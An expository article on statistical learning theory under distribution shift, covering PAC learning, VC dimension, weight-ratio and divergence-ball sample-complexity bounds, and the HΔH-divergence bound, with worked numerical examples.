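# Learning under distribution shift: when training data from one distribution guarantee accuracy on another, and how many examples that takes

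## The learning problem: training on one distribution and being judged on another

Learning under distribution shift is the part of statistical learning theory about classifiers that are trained on data from one probability distribution and then label data from another. For example, a hospital group might train a program on scans from its city clinics and use it in rural ones, or a bank might fit a credit model to last year's applicants and use it to score this year's. Accuracy often drops in such cases. The aim is to establish when accuracy on the new distribution can still be guaranteed, and how many training examples the guarantee requires.

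Most of this work extends a framework for the simpler case in which the training and test distributions are the same. That framework goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and looked for classes of concepts that a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps.

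### Inputs, labels and errors

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the example of learning what counts as a man of "medium build". Suppose the term means weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner does not know these limits. It receives a list of men's heights and weights, each labelled "medium" or "not medium", and must produce a rule for classifying men who are not on the list.

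In this example, an input x is a pair of numbers, height and weight, and a label y is 0 or 1. Examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). A classifier h is any function that assigns a label to every input, and its error is the probability that h(x) differs from y for a new pair (x, y) drawn from that distribution. The m labelled training examples come from the source distribution, and the cases the finished classifier has to label come from the target distribution. Every classifier therefore has a source error and a target error, and only the target error matters to the user. In the classical theory the two distributions are the same, so the two errors are equal, and we assume this until we introduce shift below.

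A learner also needs a restriction on the rules it considers. If it can choose any rule, it can memorise the labels of the men on the list and answer "not medium" for everybody else, making no training errors without learning anything about other men. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers that the learner searches, or against which its result is compared. For medium build, the natural H is the set of all rectangles with sides parallel to the height and weight axes, but H could also be all neural networks of a given architecture. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the classifier in H with the fewest errors on the training sample.

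The realizable case assumes that some classifier in H makes no errors. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner only has to come close to the error of the best classifier in H. The realizable assumption can fail because labels are noisy, as when two men of the same height and weight get different verdicts. It can also fail without noise. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give an example in which a medical scan is detailed enough to settle whether an abnormality is present, but the rule connecting scan to diagnosis is too complicated for H.

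### The "probably approximately correct" guarantee

A finite random sample limits any promise in two ways. The sample may be freakishly unrepresentative, and even a good one misses fine detail. The guarantee therefore has two parameters, a confidence δ for the bad luck and an accuracy ε for the missing detail. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) for H with m examples if, whatever distribution generates the data,

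P[ error of the learned classifier ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

in the realizable case. In the agnostic case the learned classifier's error may exceed the smallest error in H by at most ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The same m has to work for every distribution, since the learner does not know which one it faces.

The rectangles show how one proves such a thing. Let the learner return the smallest rectangle that contains all the "medium" men in the sample. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only on men in the gap between the two. Now lay a strip along each of the four inner sides of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold probability ε/4. (If the whole rectangle holds less than ε, the error is below ε already.) Once the sample contains a man in each strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, the gap lies within the strips, and the error is at most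 ε. All m examples miss a particular strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm/4). Some strip goes unvisited with at most four times that probability, and this falls below δ when

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For an error of 5 percent and a confidence parameter of 1 percent, 480 men are enough, regardless of how height and weight vary together in the population.

### Shattering and VC dimension

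That proof relies on the geometry of rectangles. A result about arbitrary classes needs a measure of how flexible H is, and the VC dimension, a combinatorial measure named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, works. H shatters a finite set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them 0 or 1, some classifier in H produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters sets of every size.

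Thresholds on a line, for example, give label 1 to every number below some cut-off. A single point can receive either label, depending on which side of it the cut-off falls. No threshold can label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1, so d = 1. Intervals, which give label 1 to the numbers between two end points, can produce all four labellings of two points. They cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right, because an interval that contains the outer points also contains the middle one, so d = 2.

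A halfspace in the plane is everything on one side of a straight line. Halfspaces can label three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, because a line can leave all three on the same side or separate any one from the other two, and either side can get label 1. Three points on a line cannot be shattered, but one shattered set of size three is enough to make the dimension at least 3. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* shows by cases that no set of four points can be shattered. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from the corners. The dimension is therefore d = 3.

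In these examples d equals the number of adjustable parameters, as it does for rectangles (four) and for halfspaces in k-dimensional space (k + 1). The two numbers are not always equal. The sine curves sin(ωt), which label each point t on the line by the sign of the curve there, have only one parameter, ω, but infinite VC dimension.

The dimension d affects sample size because it limits how many ways H can label a finite set of points. In the realizable case, a classifier with error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). If H is finite, summing this probability over its members shows that m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε is enough for ERM. The sum is useless for infinite H, but on any fixed set of points only the distinct labellings matter. By Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension d produces at most the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to d on m points,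 which grows like m^d rather than 2^m. On 100 points, halfspaces in the plane produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings. The full proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of equal size, so that only labellings of 2m points matter. The logarithm of the number of these labellings contributes the factor d to the sample size.

### How many examples suffice without shift

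For a class of finite VC dimension with at least three classifiers, the number of examples that a learner needs is, up to constant factors,

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case,
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) states both sizes in this form as the baseline for its own results on shift. ERM attains the agnostic size. In the realizable case, the standard bound for ERM multiplies the term containing d by an extra factor of log(1/ε). The gap between that bound and the known lower bound remained open for decades until *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed it with a different learner, which takes a majority vote among classifiers, each consistent with one of many overlapping subsets of the sample.

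Blumer and colleagues proved a bound with explicit constants. In the realizable case, ERM succeeds with the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound gives these sample sizes:

| Class H | d | A labelling that defeats d + 1 points | Sufficient m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 0 on the left, 1 on the right | 1,284 |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2,568 |
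| Halfspaces in the plane | 3 | 1 on one diagonal pair, 0 on the other | 3,851 |
| Axis-parallel rectangles | 4 | 1 on the four outermost points, 0 on the fifth | 5,135 |

The direct argument for rectangles shows that 480 examples are enough, less than a tenth of the number the general formula gives. The lower bounds that Hanneke collects show that no learner can succeed with fewer than 88 examples for any class in the table. The general theory is therefore a reliable guide to how the sample size scales with d, ε and δ, but its estimate of the absolute number is rather loose.

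The agnostic case requires on the order of 1/ε² examples, rather than 1/ε, because a single mistake no longer rules out a classifier. In the realizable case it does, and a classifier with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. In the agnostic case every classifier makes mistakes, so the learner has to distinguish between similar error rates, such as 20 and 21 percent. This is like deciding which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the lower bounds in *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* are 3,122 examples in the realizable case and 31,250 in the agnostic case.

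The number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε² even when the labels are not random. Ben-David and colleagues study labels that follow a fixed rule outside H. If any two classifiers in H disagree on at most K inputs, a learner that memorises the labels it has seen needs only a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, with a factor that depends on K and d. But when the disagreements have no such limit, as with thresholds on the real line, an earlier result of Ben-David and Ruth Urner shows that the number needed still grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

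### Why no learner can do better

The lower bound in the realizable case rests on one construction. Take d inputs that H shatters, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average only (d − 1)/4 draws of the rare inputs, so usually at least half of the rare inputs never turn up. Together these unseen inputs carry probability of at least 4ε. Because H shatters the set, every possible labelling of them belongs to some classifier in H that also fits the sample perfectly. The labels already seen are then no evidence at all about the others, and the learner can only guess. If coin tosses decide the true labels, it guesses wrong half the time, for an expected error of at least 2ε, and at least one fixed labelling must be as bad as this average. When d is infinite the construction works at every size,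 so no finite sample is ever enough. (The section "How VC dimension and coverage of the target set the sample size" returns to shattered sets when source and target differ.)

### When the target differs from the source

PAC guarantees assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) points out that the PAC definition lets this distribution be unknown but measures error on it, so an input that is improbable in training is also improbable in use. The proof for rectangles relies on this to let the learner neglect a strip that few training examples fall in, because few future cases will fall there either.

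Suppose the list of men comes from an office and the rule is used in a rowing club. Men of medium weight between 5'11" and 6'0" make up, say, 1 percent of the men in the office and 20 percent of those in the club. A learned rectangle that stops at 5'11" but is otherwise perfect has a source error of 1 percent in the office and a target error of 20 percent in the club.

This is an instance of covariate shift, in which the inputs have different distributions in source and target, but the probability of each label given an input is the same. Rowers are taller than clerks, but a man of a given height and weight gets the same label in both groups. The labelling rule itself can also change, even when the inputs don't. For example, a clothing manufacturer might revise its sizes, so that a man of 5'5" and 152 pounds who was a "medium" last year is a "small" this year. Both changes can happen together,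 but they call for different remedies. Under covariate shift, the old labels remain correct, but the examples are distributed differently from the target inputs. When the labelling rule changes, some of the old labels are wrong for the target.

What a learner can do about either depends on the information it has about the target. With no information, it has to choose a classifier in advance, and any guarantee has to cover a whole family of possible targets. Aigner-Horev and colleagues, for example, bound the worst error over all distributions within a fixed divergence radius r of the source.

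The learner may instead have n unlabelled inputs from the target, which are often easy to get. In the example, the club provides its members' heights and weights, but nobody has yet judged their build. From these the learner can tell that tall men are more common in the club than in the office, and whether the club has members with combinations of height and weight never found in the office, but not whether the club means something different by "medium".

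Finally, the coach may classify a few members, which gives the learner n labelled target examples. These can reveal a change in the labelling rule as well as in the population. In the realizable case, a learner with n of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε could train on the target examples alone, so the source examples are useful only if they let the learner succeed with fewer target examples than that.

More source data do not always help. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "name the animal" and the rule "name the animal if the pixel is red, and the other animal if it is yellow" agree on every training picture, but the second is wrong on every picture with a yellow pixel. Only the distribution of inputs has changed, and even a million more photographs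 with red pixels would not distinguish the two rules. The section "Why covariate shift alone guarantees nothing" presents theorems based on this kind of example.

There are therefore two separate questions. The first is whether any finite number of source examples is enough to make the target error small. If so, the second is how that number grows with the VC dimension d. Without shift, d determines both answers, since a class with finite d is learnable and the sample size grows in proportion to d. With shift, the answers also depend on how well the source covers the target and on what the learner knows about the target.

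## How VC dimension and coverage of the target set the sample size

A training sample can rule out a classifier only if the classifier makes a mistake on it. The rectangle that stopped at 5'11" was wrong about one man in five at the rowing club, but only one man in a hundred at the office would have exposed the error. A large enough office sample will still include such men, so the learner will correct the rectangle. The required sample size depends on how much rarer such inputs are in the source than in the target.

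### The weight ratio

For an event E, such as "taller than 5'11"", let S(E) be its probability under the source distribution and T(E) its probability under the target distribution. The weight ratio is

C = the smallest value of S(E)/T(E) over all events E with T(E) > 0

C is the smallest ratio of an event's probability under the source to its probability under the target (strictly the infimum, since there may be no smallest value). The event that contains every input has a ratio of 1, so C lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only if the distributions are identical. In the example, C is at most 1/20 because the men the rectangle misclassifies are 20 times as common in the club as in the office. When the inputs have densities, 1/C is the largest importance weight, so C = 0.05 means that no kind of input is more than 20 times as common in the target as in the source.

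If the weight ratio is C, the source distribution S can be treated as a mixture that draws from the target distribution T with probability C and from some other distribution the rest of the time. This works because S(E) − C·T(E) is never negative, so what remains after the subtraction can be rescaled into a distribution. A sample of m source examples therefore contains about Cm examples that can be treated as draws from the target, although nobody can tell which ones they are. This suggests that a learner needs about 1/C times as many examples as it would without shift, which is correct in the realizable case.

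Requiring C to be positive is strict, because C is zero if even one target input in a million is of a kind that never occurs in the source. C can also be zero when every input occurs in both. Suppose the clerks' heights follow a bell curve and the rowers' heights follow the same curve moved up by one standard deviation. The ratio of rowers to clerks at a given height grows without limit as height increases, so C is zero. But extremely tall men are rare among the rowers too, and a learner that is allowed to err on 5 percent of rowers can ignore them.

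Aaronson and colleagues therefore use a version of the ratio that considers only events of target probability at least ε:

C(ε) = the smallest value of S(E)/T(E) over all events E with T(E) ≥ ε.

They take it from *Domain adaptation*, a paper of 2012 that asks whether a larger sample from the wrong distribution can replace a sample from the right one. For the two bell curves, the worst event of target probability 5 percent consists of the tallest 5 percent of rowers. Only 0.41 percent of clerks are that tall, so C(0.05) is about 0.08, although C is zero. For an accuracy of 1 percent the ratio falls to 0.044. C(ε) is never smaller than C, and it can take the place of C in the upper bound that follows. (Other cases in which learning succeeds despite an unbounded ratio come up in "How labelled target examples change the rate".)

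### How many source examples are enough

Assume covariate shift and the realizable case, so that some f in H labels every source and target input correctly. For any classifier h, let E be the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. The source error of h is S(E) and its target error is T(E). If the target error is at least ε, the definition of the weight ratio gives

source error = S(E) ≥ C(ε) · T(E) ≥ εC(ε).

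Every classifier that is bad on the target is thus also somewhat bad on the source, and the theory without shift gives the number of examples that rules out all such classifiers. The only change is that εC replaces ε. Aaronson and colleagues prove their theorem on the weight ratio in this way. With the explicit constants of Blumer and colleagues, ERM reaches target error ε with probability at least 1 − δ if m is at least the larger of

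(4/(εC)) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/(εC)) log₂(13/(εC)).

The required sample size depends on the VC dimension d and the weight ratio C through the product of d and 1/C. Apart from the logarithm, making the VC dimension ten times larger increases the sample size as much as reducing the source's coverage of the target to a tenth.

The learner still runs ordinary ERM on the source examples, without importance weights or target inputs. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, draws this conclusion for any class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect classifier for the source. The weight ratio matters only for deciding how many examples to collect. Choosing that number requires knowing the ratio, or at least a lower bound on it, and the source sample alone contains no information about it.

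Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, start from the same inequality, written as a bound on target error of 1/C times source error. They conclude that any class that is efficiently learnable without shift is also efficiently learnable with shift, using a number of examples polynomial in 1/C. They warn that the degree of the polynomial could be high, but the bound above shows that the degree is essentially one for a class of finite VC dimension in the realizable case.

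Pagnoni and colleagues also analyse rejection sampling for discrete inputs. The learner estimates both input distributions, then keeps each source example with probability proportional to its estimated importance weight, so that the kept examples resemble a target sample. Their bound grows as 1/C². For C = 0.01 that is a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 times a logarithm for plain ERM. These bounds therefore give no reason to discard source examples when some classifier in H is perfect.

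The logarithmic factor comes from requiring the learner to be proper, meaning that it must return a member of H, as ERM does. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, proper learners cannot in general avoid the factor of log(1/ε) in the realizable case, even without shift. Hanneke's majority vote, which need not belong to H, avoids it. The method also works under shift, because the inequality between source and target error holds for any classifier. When run to source error εC, it reaches target error ε with on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(εC) examples.

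### Why no learner can manage with fewer

Pagnoni and colleagues leave a general lower bound for future research. A simple lower bound follows from the shattered-set construction in the previous section, using different probabilities for the source and target.

Suppose H shatters a set of d ≥ 2 inputs, of which one is common and the other d − 1 are rare. The rare inputs have a total probability of 4ε in the target and 4εC in the source, spread evenly among them in both cases, and the common input has the rest. Each rare input is then C times as probable in the source as in the target, while the common input is more probable in the source, so the weight ratio between the two distributions is exactly C. The restricted ratio C(ε) is also C, because the rare inputs together have target probability above ε. A separate fair coin toss determines the label of each rare input. Because H shatters the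 set, the problem is realizable whatever the labels are.

A particular rare input turns up in a single source draw with probability 4εC/(d − 1). A sample of m examples therefore misses it with probability at least 1 − 4εCm/(d − 1). When that happens, the learner's label for it is wrong with probability one half, whatever the learner does. Adding this up over all the rare inputs gives

expected target error ≥ ½ · 4ε · (1 − 4εCm/(d − 1)) = 2ε (1 − 4εCm/(d − 1)).

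This is greater than ε unless

m ≥ (d − 1)/(8εC).

As in the case without shift, some fixed labelling is at least as bad as this average. The argument holds even if the learner knows the exact probability of every input in both source and target, or has unlimited unlabelled target data, because it must still guess the label of any input it has not seen labelled.

A guarantee that may fail with probability δ can hold even when the average error is above ε. If the learner labels the common input correctly, its target error is at most 4ε, so a learner that meets the guarantee has an average error of at most (1 − δ)ε + δ · 4ε = (1 + 3δ)ε. Comparing this with the lower bound on the average gives m ≥ (1 − 3δ)(d − 1)/(8εC). For δ = 0.01, this requirement is only 3 percent smaller than before.

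The log(1/δ) term comes from a single rare input, with target probability slightly above ε and source probability εC. A sample of m examples misses this input with probability (1 − εC)^m, and the learner then guesses its label wrong half the time. Keeping the risk of a wrong guess below δ takes about ln(1/(2δ))/(εC) examples. Together, the two lower bounds are of order (d + log(1/δ))/(εC), which matches the upper bound for Hanneke's learner. So in the realizable case, the sample size needed for the hardest pairs of distributions with a given weight ratio is known up to a constant factor.

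A different proof, based on counting bits, shows the roles of d and C more clearly. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses it to derive the classical lower bound without shift. The labels of the rare inputs are random coin tosses, and a learner with target error at most ε gets at least three quarters of them right. For small δ, it can only do this if the sample contains about 0.19 bits of information per rare input. Under shift, a source example gives one bit of information about these labels if it shows a rare input and none otherwise, so the average is at most 4εC bits per example. Dividing the total information needed, which grows with d, by this average again gives a number of examples proportional to d/(εC), though with a smaller constant than in the direct argument.

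For d = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bounds give these sample sizes:

| Weight ratio C | Fewest examples for an average error of ε, in the hardest case | Enough for ERM in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 2,498 | 1.3 million |
| 0.1 | 24,975 | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 249,750 | 235 million |
| 0.001 | 2,497,500 | 2.9 billion |

At C = 0.01 the learner may need about 250,000 source examples where about 2,500 might have been enough without shift. In these hard cases one labelled target example is as useful as a hundred labelled source examples, which matters when deciding how to spend a labelling budget. The two columns differ so much mostly because the constants in the formula of Blumer and colleagues are generous. The logarithm only makes the last column grow somewhat faster than 1/C.

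These are worst cases over all pairs of distributions with a given C, and a small C is sometimes harmless. If the club had many men of seven feet, C would be tiny, but if every classifier in H already labelled men that tall as not medium, the learner would lose nothing by having none in its training data. The ratio covers every event, including those on which no two classifiers in H could disagree. The section "Bounds that compare the two distributions through the hypothesis class" describes measures that ignore such events.

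### When no classifier in H is perfect

The upper bound divides source error by C, which is harmless if the learner can make source error as small as it likes, but in the agnostic case it cannot. If the best classifier in H has a source error of 2 percent and C = 0.01, the upper bound on its target error is 200 percent, which is no limit at all. Ben-David lists this as a drawback of the weight-ratio assumption and notes that the problem arises both when labels are noisy and when H is too simple for the true rule.

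Aaronson and colleagues work out what remains of the guarantee. Their theorem is about classifiers that depend on few features, but the argument applies to any H of finite VC dimension. Let opt be the smallest source error in H, and let g be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, the joint error λ. With a number of examples of order (d + log(1/δ))/(εC)², ERM finds a classifier h with source error at most opt + εC. Wherever h and g disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so in the source they disagree with probability at most

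opt + εC + (source error of g).

Dividing by C limits how often they disagree in the target, and adding the target error of g gives

target error of h ≤ (opt + λ)/C + ε.

Since λ is at least as large as opt, the bound is at least 2·opt/C. For C = 0.01, the bound is therefore at least 1, and guarantees nothing, once the best source error reaches 0.5%. The sample size is also large: about 4 billion for the same C, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05.

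This loss can be a real failure of ERM rather than a weakness in the proof. Suppose that 1 percent of the scans in the city clinics come from an old type of scanner, and that the rural clinics use only this type. Let H contain two classifiers. The first is right on every scan from a new scanner and wrong on every scan from an old one. The second is right on every scan from an old scanner and wrong on 2 percent of those from new ones. Their source errors are 1 percent and 1.98 percent. As the number of city scans grows, the probability that ERM chooses the first classifier approaches 1. That classifier is wrong about every rural patient, although the second would make no errors there.

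In the realizable case, the 99 percent of examples in the mixture that do not resemble the target neither helped nor misled the learner, because a perfect classifier fits them too. In this example, fitting them conflicts with fitting the 1 percent that do resemble the target, and the learner favors the 99 percent because there are more of them. A learner that knows the importance weights can correct for this, as "Reweighting the training examples" explains.

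Without any target data, however, the learner may be unable to correct for the shift. Ben-David gives an example in which the source is uniform on a square and H consists of the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Many of these halfspaces have the same source error. Which of them is best for the target depends on which half of a certain region contains more of the target inputs, and the learner cannot determine this from any number of labelled source examples, even though the weight ratio is positive throughout. Unlabelled target inputs would be enough to determine it, whereas in the realizable case the learner could do without them.

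### An unknown target within a divergence ball

A limit on the ratio for every event is a lot to assume about a target that nobody has sampled. A milder assumption limits the importance weight on average. Let w be the importance weight, the density of the target divided by that of the source, and let E_S denote an average over the source. For an order k > 1, the Cressie–Read divergence of the target from the source is

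D_k = (E_S[w^k] − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

For k = 2 this is half the variance of w, a normalised form of the chi-squared divergence. Aigner-Horev and colleagues require a learner to be accurate on every target whose divergence is at most r. In the realizable case, the learner's largest error over these targets must be at most ε. In the agnostic case, it must be within ε of the smallest worst-case error that any hypothesis in H achieves.

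The assumption covers some shifts that the weight ratio excludes. For the two bell curves of clerks and rowers, C is zero because w has no upper limit, but E_S[w²] is about 2.72 and the chi-squared divergence is only 0.86. Conversely, a weight ratio of C implies E_S[w²] ≤ 1/C, so the divergence is at most (1/C − 1)/2, or 49.5 for C = 0.01. The assumption still doesn't cover inputs that never occur in the source, such as the photographs with a yellow pixel, because a target within any finite radius gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero in the source.

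The weights here apply to pairs of input and label. In the realizable case, wrongly labelled pairs have probability zero in the source and therefore in every permitted target, so the only possible shift is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs. With noisy labels, a permitted target may also have more label noise than the source.

How much harm can a target in the ball do? Let E be the event that a classifier errs, let p be its source probability, and let 1_E equal 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. The target probability of E is E_S[w·1_E], so it exceeds p by E_S[(w − 1)·1_E]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

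E_S[(w − 1)·1_E] ≤ √(E_S[(w − 1)²]) · √(E_S[1_E]) ≤ √(2r) · √p.

The target error is therefore at most p + √(2rp). Since w − 1 averages to zero, one may subtract p from 1_E before applying the inequality, and this sharpens the bound to

p + √(2rp(1 − p)).

The sharper bound is exact because some permitted target attains it. That target raises the weight of all the classifier's errors by one common factor and lowers the weight of everything else by another. When the source error p is at least 1/(1 + 2r), some permitted target consists entirely of errors. For r = 1, a source error of 0.1 percent can become a target error of 4.6 percent, 1 percent can become 15 percent, and a third or more can become 100 percent.

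The worst-case error thus depends only on p and never falls as p rises. A classifier with the fewest errors on the sample therefore also has the smallest worst-case error on the sample, so ordinary ERM solves the robust problem without the learner needing to know r. Aigner-Horev and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work. The radius affects only how precisely the learner must estimate source errors, and therefore how many examples it needs.

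To reduce the worst-case error to ε, the learner must reduce the source error to about ε²/(2r), if r is not too small. Substituting this for ε in the realizable bound without shift gives a sample size of order r(d + log(1/δ))/ε². For r = 1 and ε = 0.05, the exact formula requires a source error of 0.12 percent, 42 times smaller than ε. With d = 1,000, this raises the lower bound for shattered sets from about 2,500 examples to about 105,000.

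That figure assumes that the target may depend on the classifier the learner has chosen. The order of magnitude would be the same if the target were fixed beforehand, even if the learner were told what it is. In the construction with one common input and d − 1 rare ones, suppose the rare inputs again have target probability 4ε and have the smallest source probability that the radius permits, about 8ε²/r. The learner then needs at least about r(d − 1)/(16ε²) examples. An exact calculation for the same numbers gives about 29,000, still twelve times the figure without shift.

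### The rates for all orders

For other orders k, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. An event of source probability p has target probability at most

(1 + k(k − 1)r)^(1/k) · p^(1 − 1/k).

For a fixed order, the source error therefore has to fall to about ε^(k/(k−1)) / r^(1/(k−1)) when r is large compared with ε. Write k* for the exponent k/(k − 1), which is 2 for k = 2, larger for smaller k, and close to 1 for large k. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε and δ, the number of examples has the order

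- (d + log(1/δ)) · max(1/ε, r^(1/(k−1))/ε^(k*)) in the realizable case,
- (d + log(1/δ)) · max(1/ε², r^(1/(k−1))/ε^(max(k*, 2))) in the agnostic case.

The realizable rate is tight up to constants that depend on k, and the agnostic rate is tight up to such constants and logarithmic factors. As before, Hanneke's majority vote achieves the realizable rate without a logarithmic factor, and for some classes no proper learner can. In both cases the VC dimension enters as a multiplicative factor, as it does without shift.

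In the agnostic case, the learner has to compare classifiers whose source errors may be far from zero. With m examples, it can estimate a source error of size p to within about √(pd/m), so small errors are easier to estimate. But the worst-case target error rises with p at a rate of about 1 + (r/p)^(1/k), so uncertainty about the source error is magnified more when that error is small. For k = 2, multiplying √(pd/m) by √(r/p) gives √(rd/m), which doesn't depend on p, and setting this equal to ε gives m = rd/ε². For k below 2, the magnification grows faster than the estimation uncertainty shrinks as p approaches zero, so classifiers with source errors near zero are the hardest to judge, and the exponent of 1/ε rises above 2. For k above 2, the larger source errors determine the rate, and the exponent stays at 2.

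For d = 1,000, r = 1 and ε = 0.05, the parts of the rates that contain d are as follows:

| Order k | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 89,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 1.5 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |

The rates leave out constants that depend on k, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. For the chi-squared divergence, shift multiplies the number of examples needed in the realizable case by 20 but leaves the number in the agnostic case unchanged. An agnostic learner already has to estimate error rates very precisely, and for a radius of 1 this precision is enough to cover the shift.

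The result also closes a gap left by earlier bounds. For the chi-squared divergence, Zhou and Liu showed in 2023 that the number of examples needed is between the orders d/ε and d/ε² in the realizable case, and between d/ε² and d/ε⁴ in the agnostic case. For ε = 0.05 and d = 1,000, the agnostic range runs from 400,000 to 160 million. The new result shows that the number is of order d/ε² in both cases. The exponent of 4 comes from assuming the greatest possible magnification for every classifier, including those whose errors are too large to be magnified that much. The new rates also return to the classical ones as r shrinks to zero, as they should, whereas the earlier agnostic bound grows without limit.

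The target error can be large even when the agnostic rate is favourable, because the guarantee compares the learner with the smallest worst-case error in H, which can itself be large. If the best classifier has a source error of 5 percent, its worst-case error for r = 1 is 36 percent, so the learner's target error is guaranteed only to be at most 36 percent plus ε. Dividing by C has the same weakness, though the problem is milder here for moderate r.

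A divergence ball does not always require fewer examples than a coverage bound. A target with C = 0.01 lies within a chi-squared radius of 49.5. For ε = 0.05 and d = 1,000, the realizable rate for that radius is about 20 million examples, while d/(εC) is 2 million. If the importance weights are known to be at most 100, it is better to use that bound directly, because the ball also contains targets with much larger weights on rare events.

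As k approaches 1, the exponent k* grows without limit. At k = 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over the target. Within a Kullback–Leibler radius r, an event of small source probability p can have a target probability of about r/ln(1/p), which falls very slowly as p falls. For r = 1, a target error of 5 percent requires a source error of about 4 in 100 billion. With d = 1,000, the lower bound for shattered sets is then more than 3 trillion examples. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the exact rates for this divergence as an open problem and suggest that they may not be polynomial in 1/ε.

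## Bounds that compare the two distributions through the hypothesis class

The weight ratio compares source and target on every event, including those on which all classifiers in H may agree, such as a man being seven feet tall. The bounds in this section compare the two distributions only on sets of inputs where two classifiers in H disagree. They can therefore give a guarantee even when the weight ratio is zero, and the learner can estimate part of the guarantee from unlabelled inputs.

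### The divergence and the bound

For two classifiers h and h′, let S(h ≠ h′) be the probability that they disagree on a source input, and T(h ≠ h′) the probability that they disagree on a target input. The HΔH-divergence is

div(S, T) = 2 · the largest value of |S(h ≠ h′) − T(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

The HΔH-divergence is named after HΔH, the collection of all regions on which two classifiers in H disagree. The divergence is 0 if each pair of classifiers disagrees as often in the source as in the target. It reaches its maximum of 2 if some pair always agrees in one distribution and always disagrees in the other.

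In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a first version of a bound on target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave it the form that later work uses. For every h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ div(S, T) + λ.

Here λ is again the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error in H, and g is the classifier that achieves it. If h is wrong about a target input, then either g is wrong about it too or h and g disagree, so

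target error of h ≤ target error of g + T(h ≠ g).

T(h ≠ g) is at most S(h ≠ g) + ½ div(S, T), by the definition of the divergence. S(h ≠ g) is at most the source error of h plus the source error of g, as in the agnostic weight-ratio bound. Substituting both inequalities gives the bound, because the source and target errors of g add up to λ.

The proof doesn't assume covariate shift. If the same inputs have different labels in the source and target, no classifier can classify them correctly in both, so λ rises.

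The bound adds a penalty to the source error, whereas the weight-ratio bound divides by C. This does not help in the scanner example, where few of the city scans and all of the rural scans come from old machines. The two classifiers disagree on 2.98 percent of city scans and on every rural scan, so half the divergence is 97.02 percent, and λ is 1.98 percent. For the classifier that fails on old scanners, the bound is 1 + 97.02 + 1.98 = 100 percent, which equals its target error. For the other classifier, the bound is 100.98 percent, although it makes no target errors. Every classifier in H gets the same penalty, so the bound cannot help the learner choose between them.

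### The divergence for thresholds

Two thresholds on a line disagree exactly on the inputs between their cut-offs. Half the divergence is therefore the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and target distributions assign to the same interval.

The heights of the clerks and rowers follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The curves cross midway between the two means, and 69.1 percent of the clerks but only 30.9 percent of the rowers are shorter than that. No interval of heights gives a larger difference between the groups, so half the divergence is 38.3 percent. If some threshold classifies everyone correctly, λ is zero, and the bound guarantees only that a classifier with no source errors has a target error of at most 38.3 percent. The restricted weight ratio gave a better guarantee for the realizable case, where a source error below 0.41 percent keeps the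 target error below 5 percent. More source examples don't lower the 38.3 percent, because they reduce only the first of the bound's three terms.

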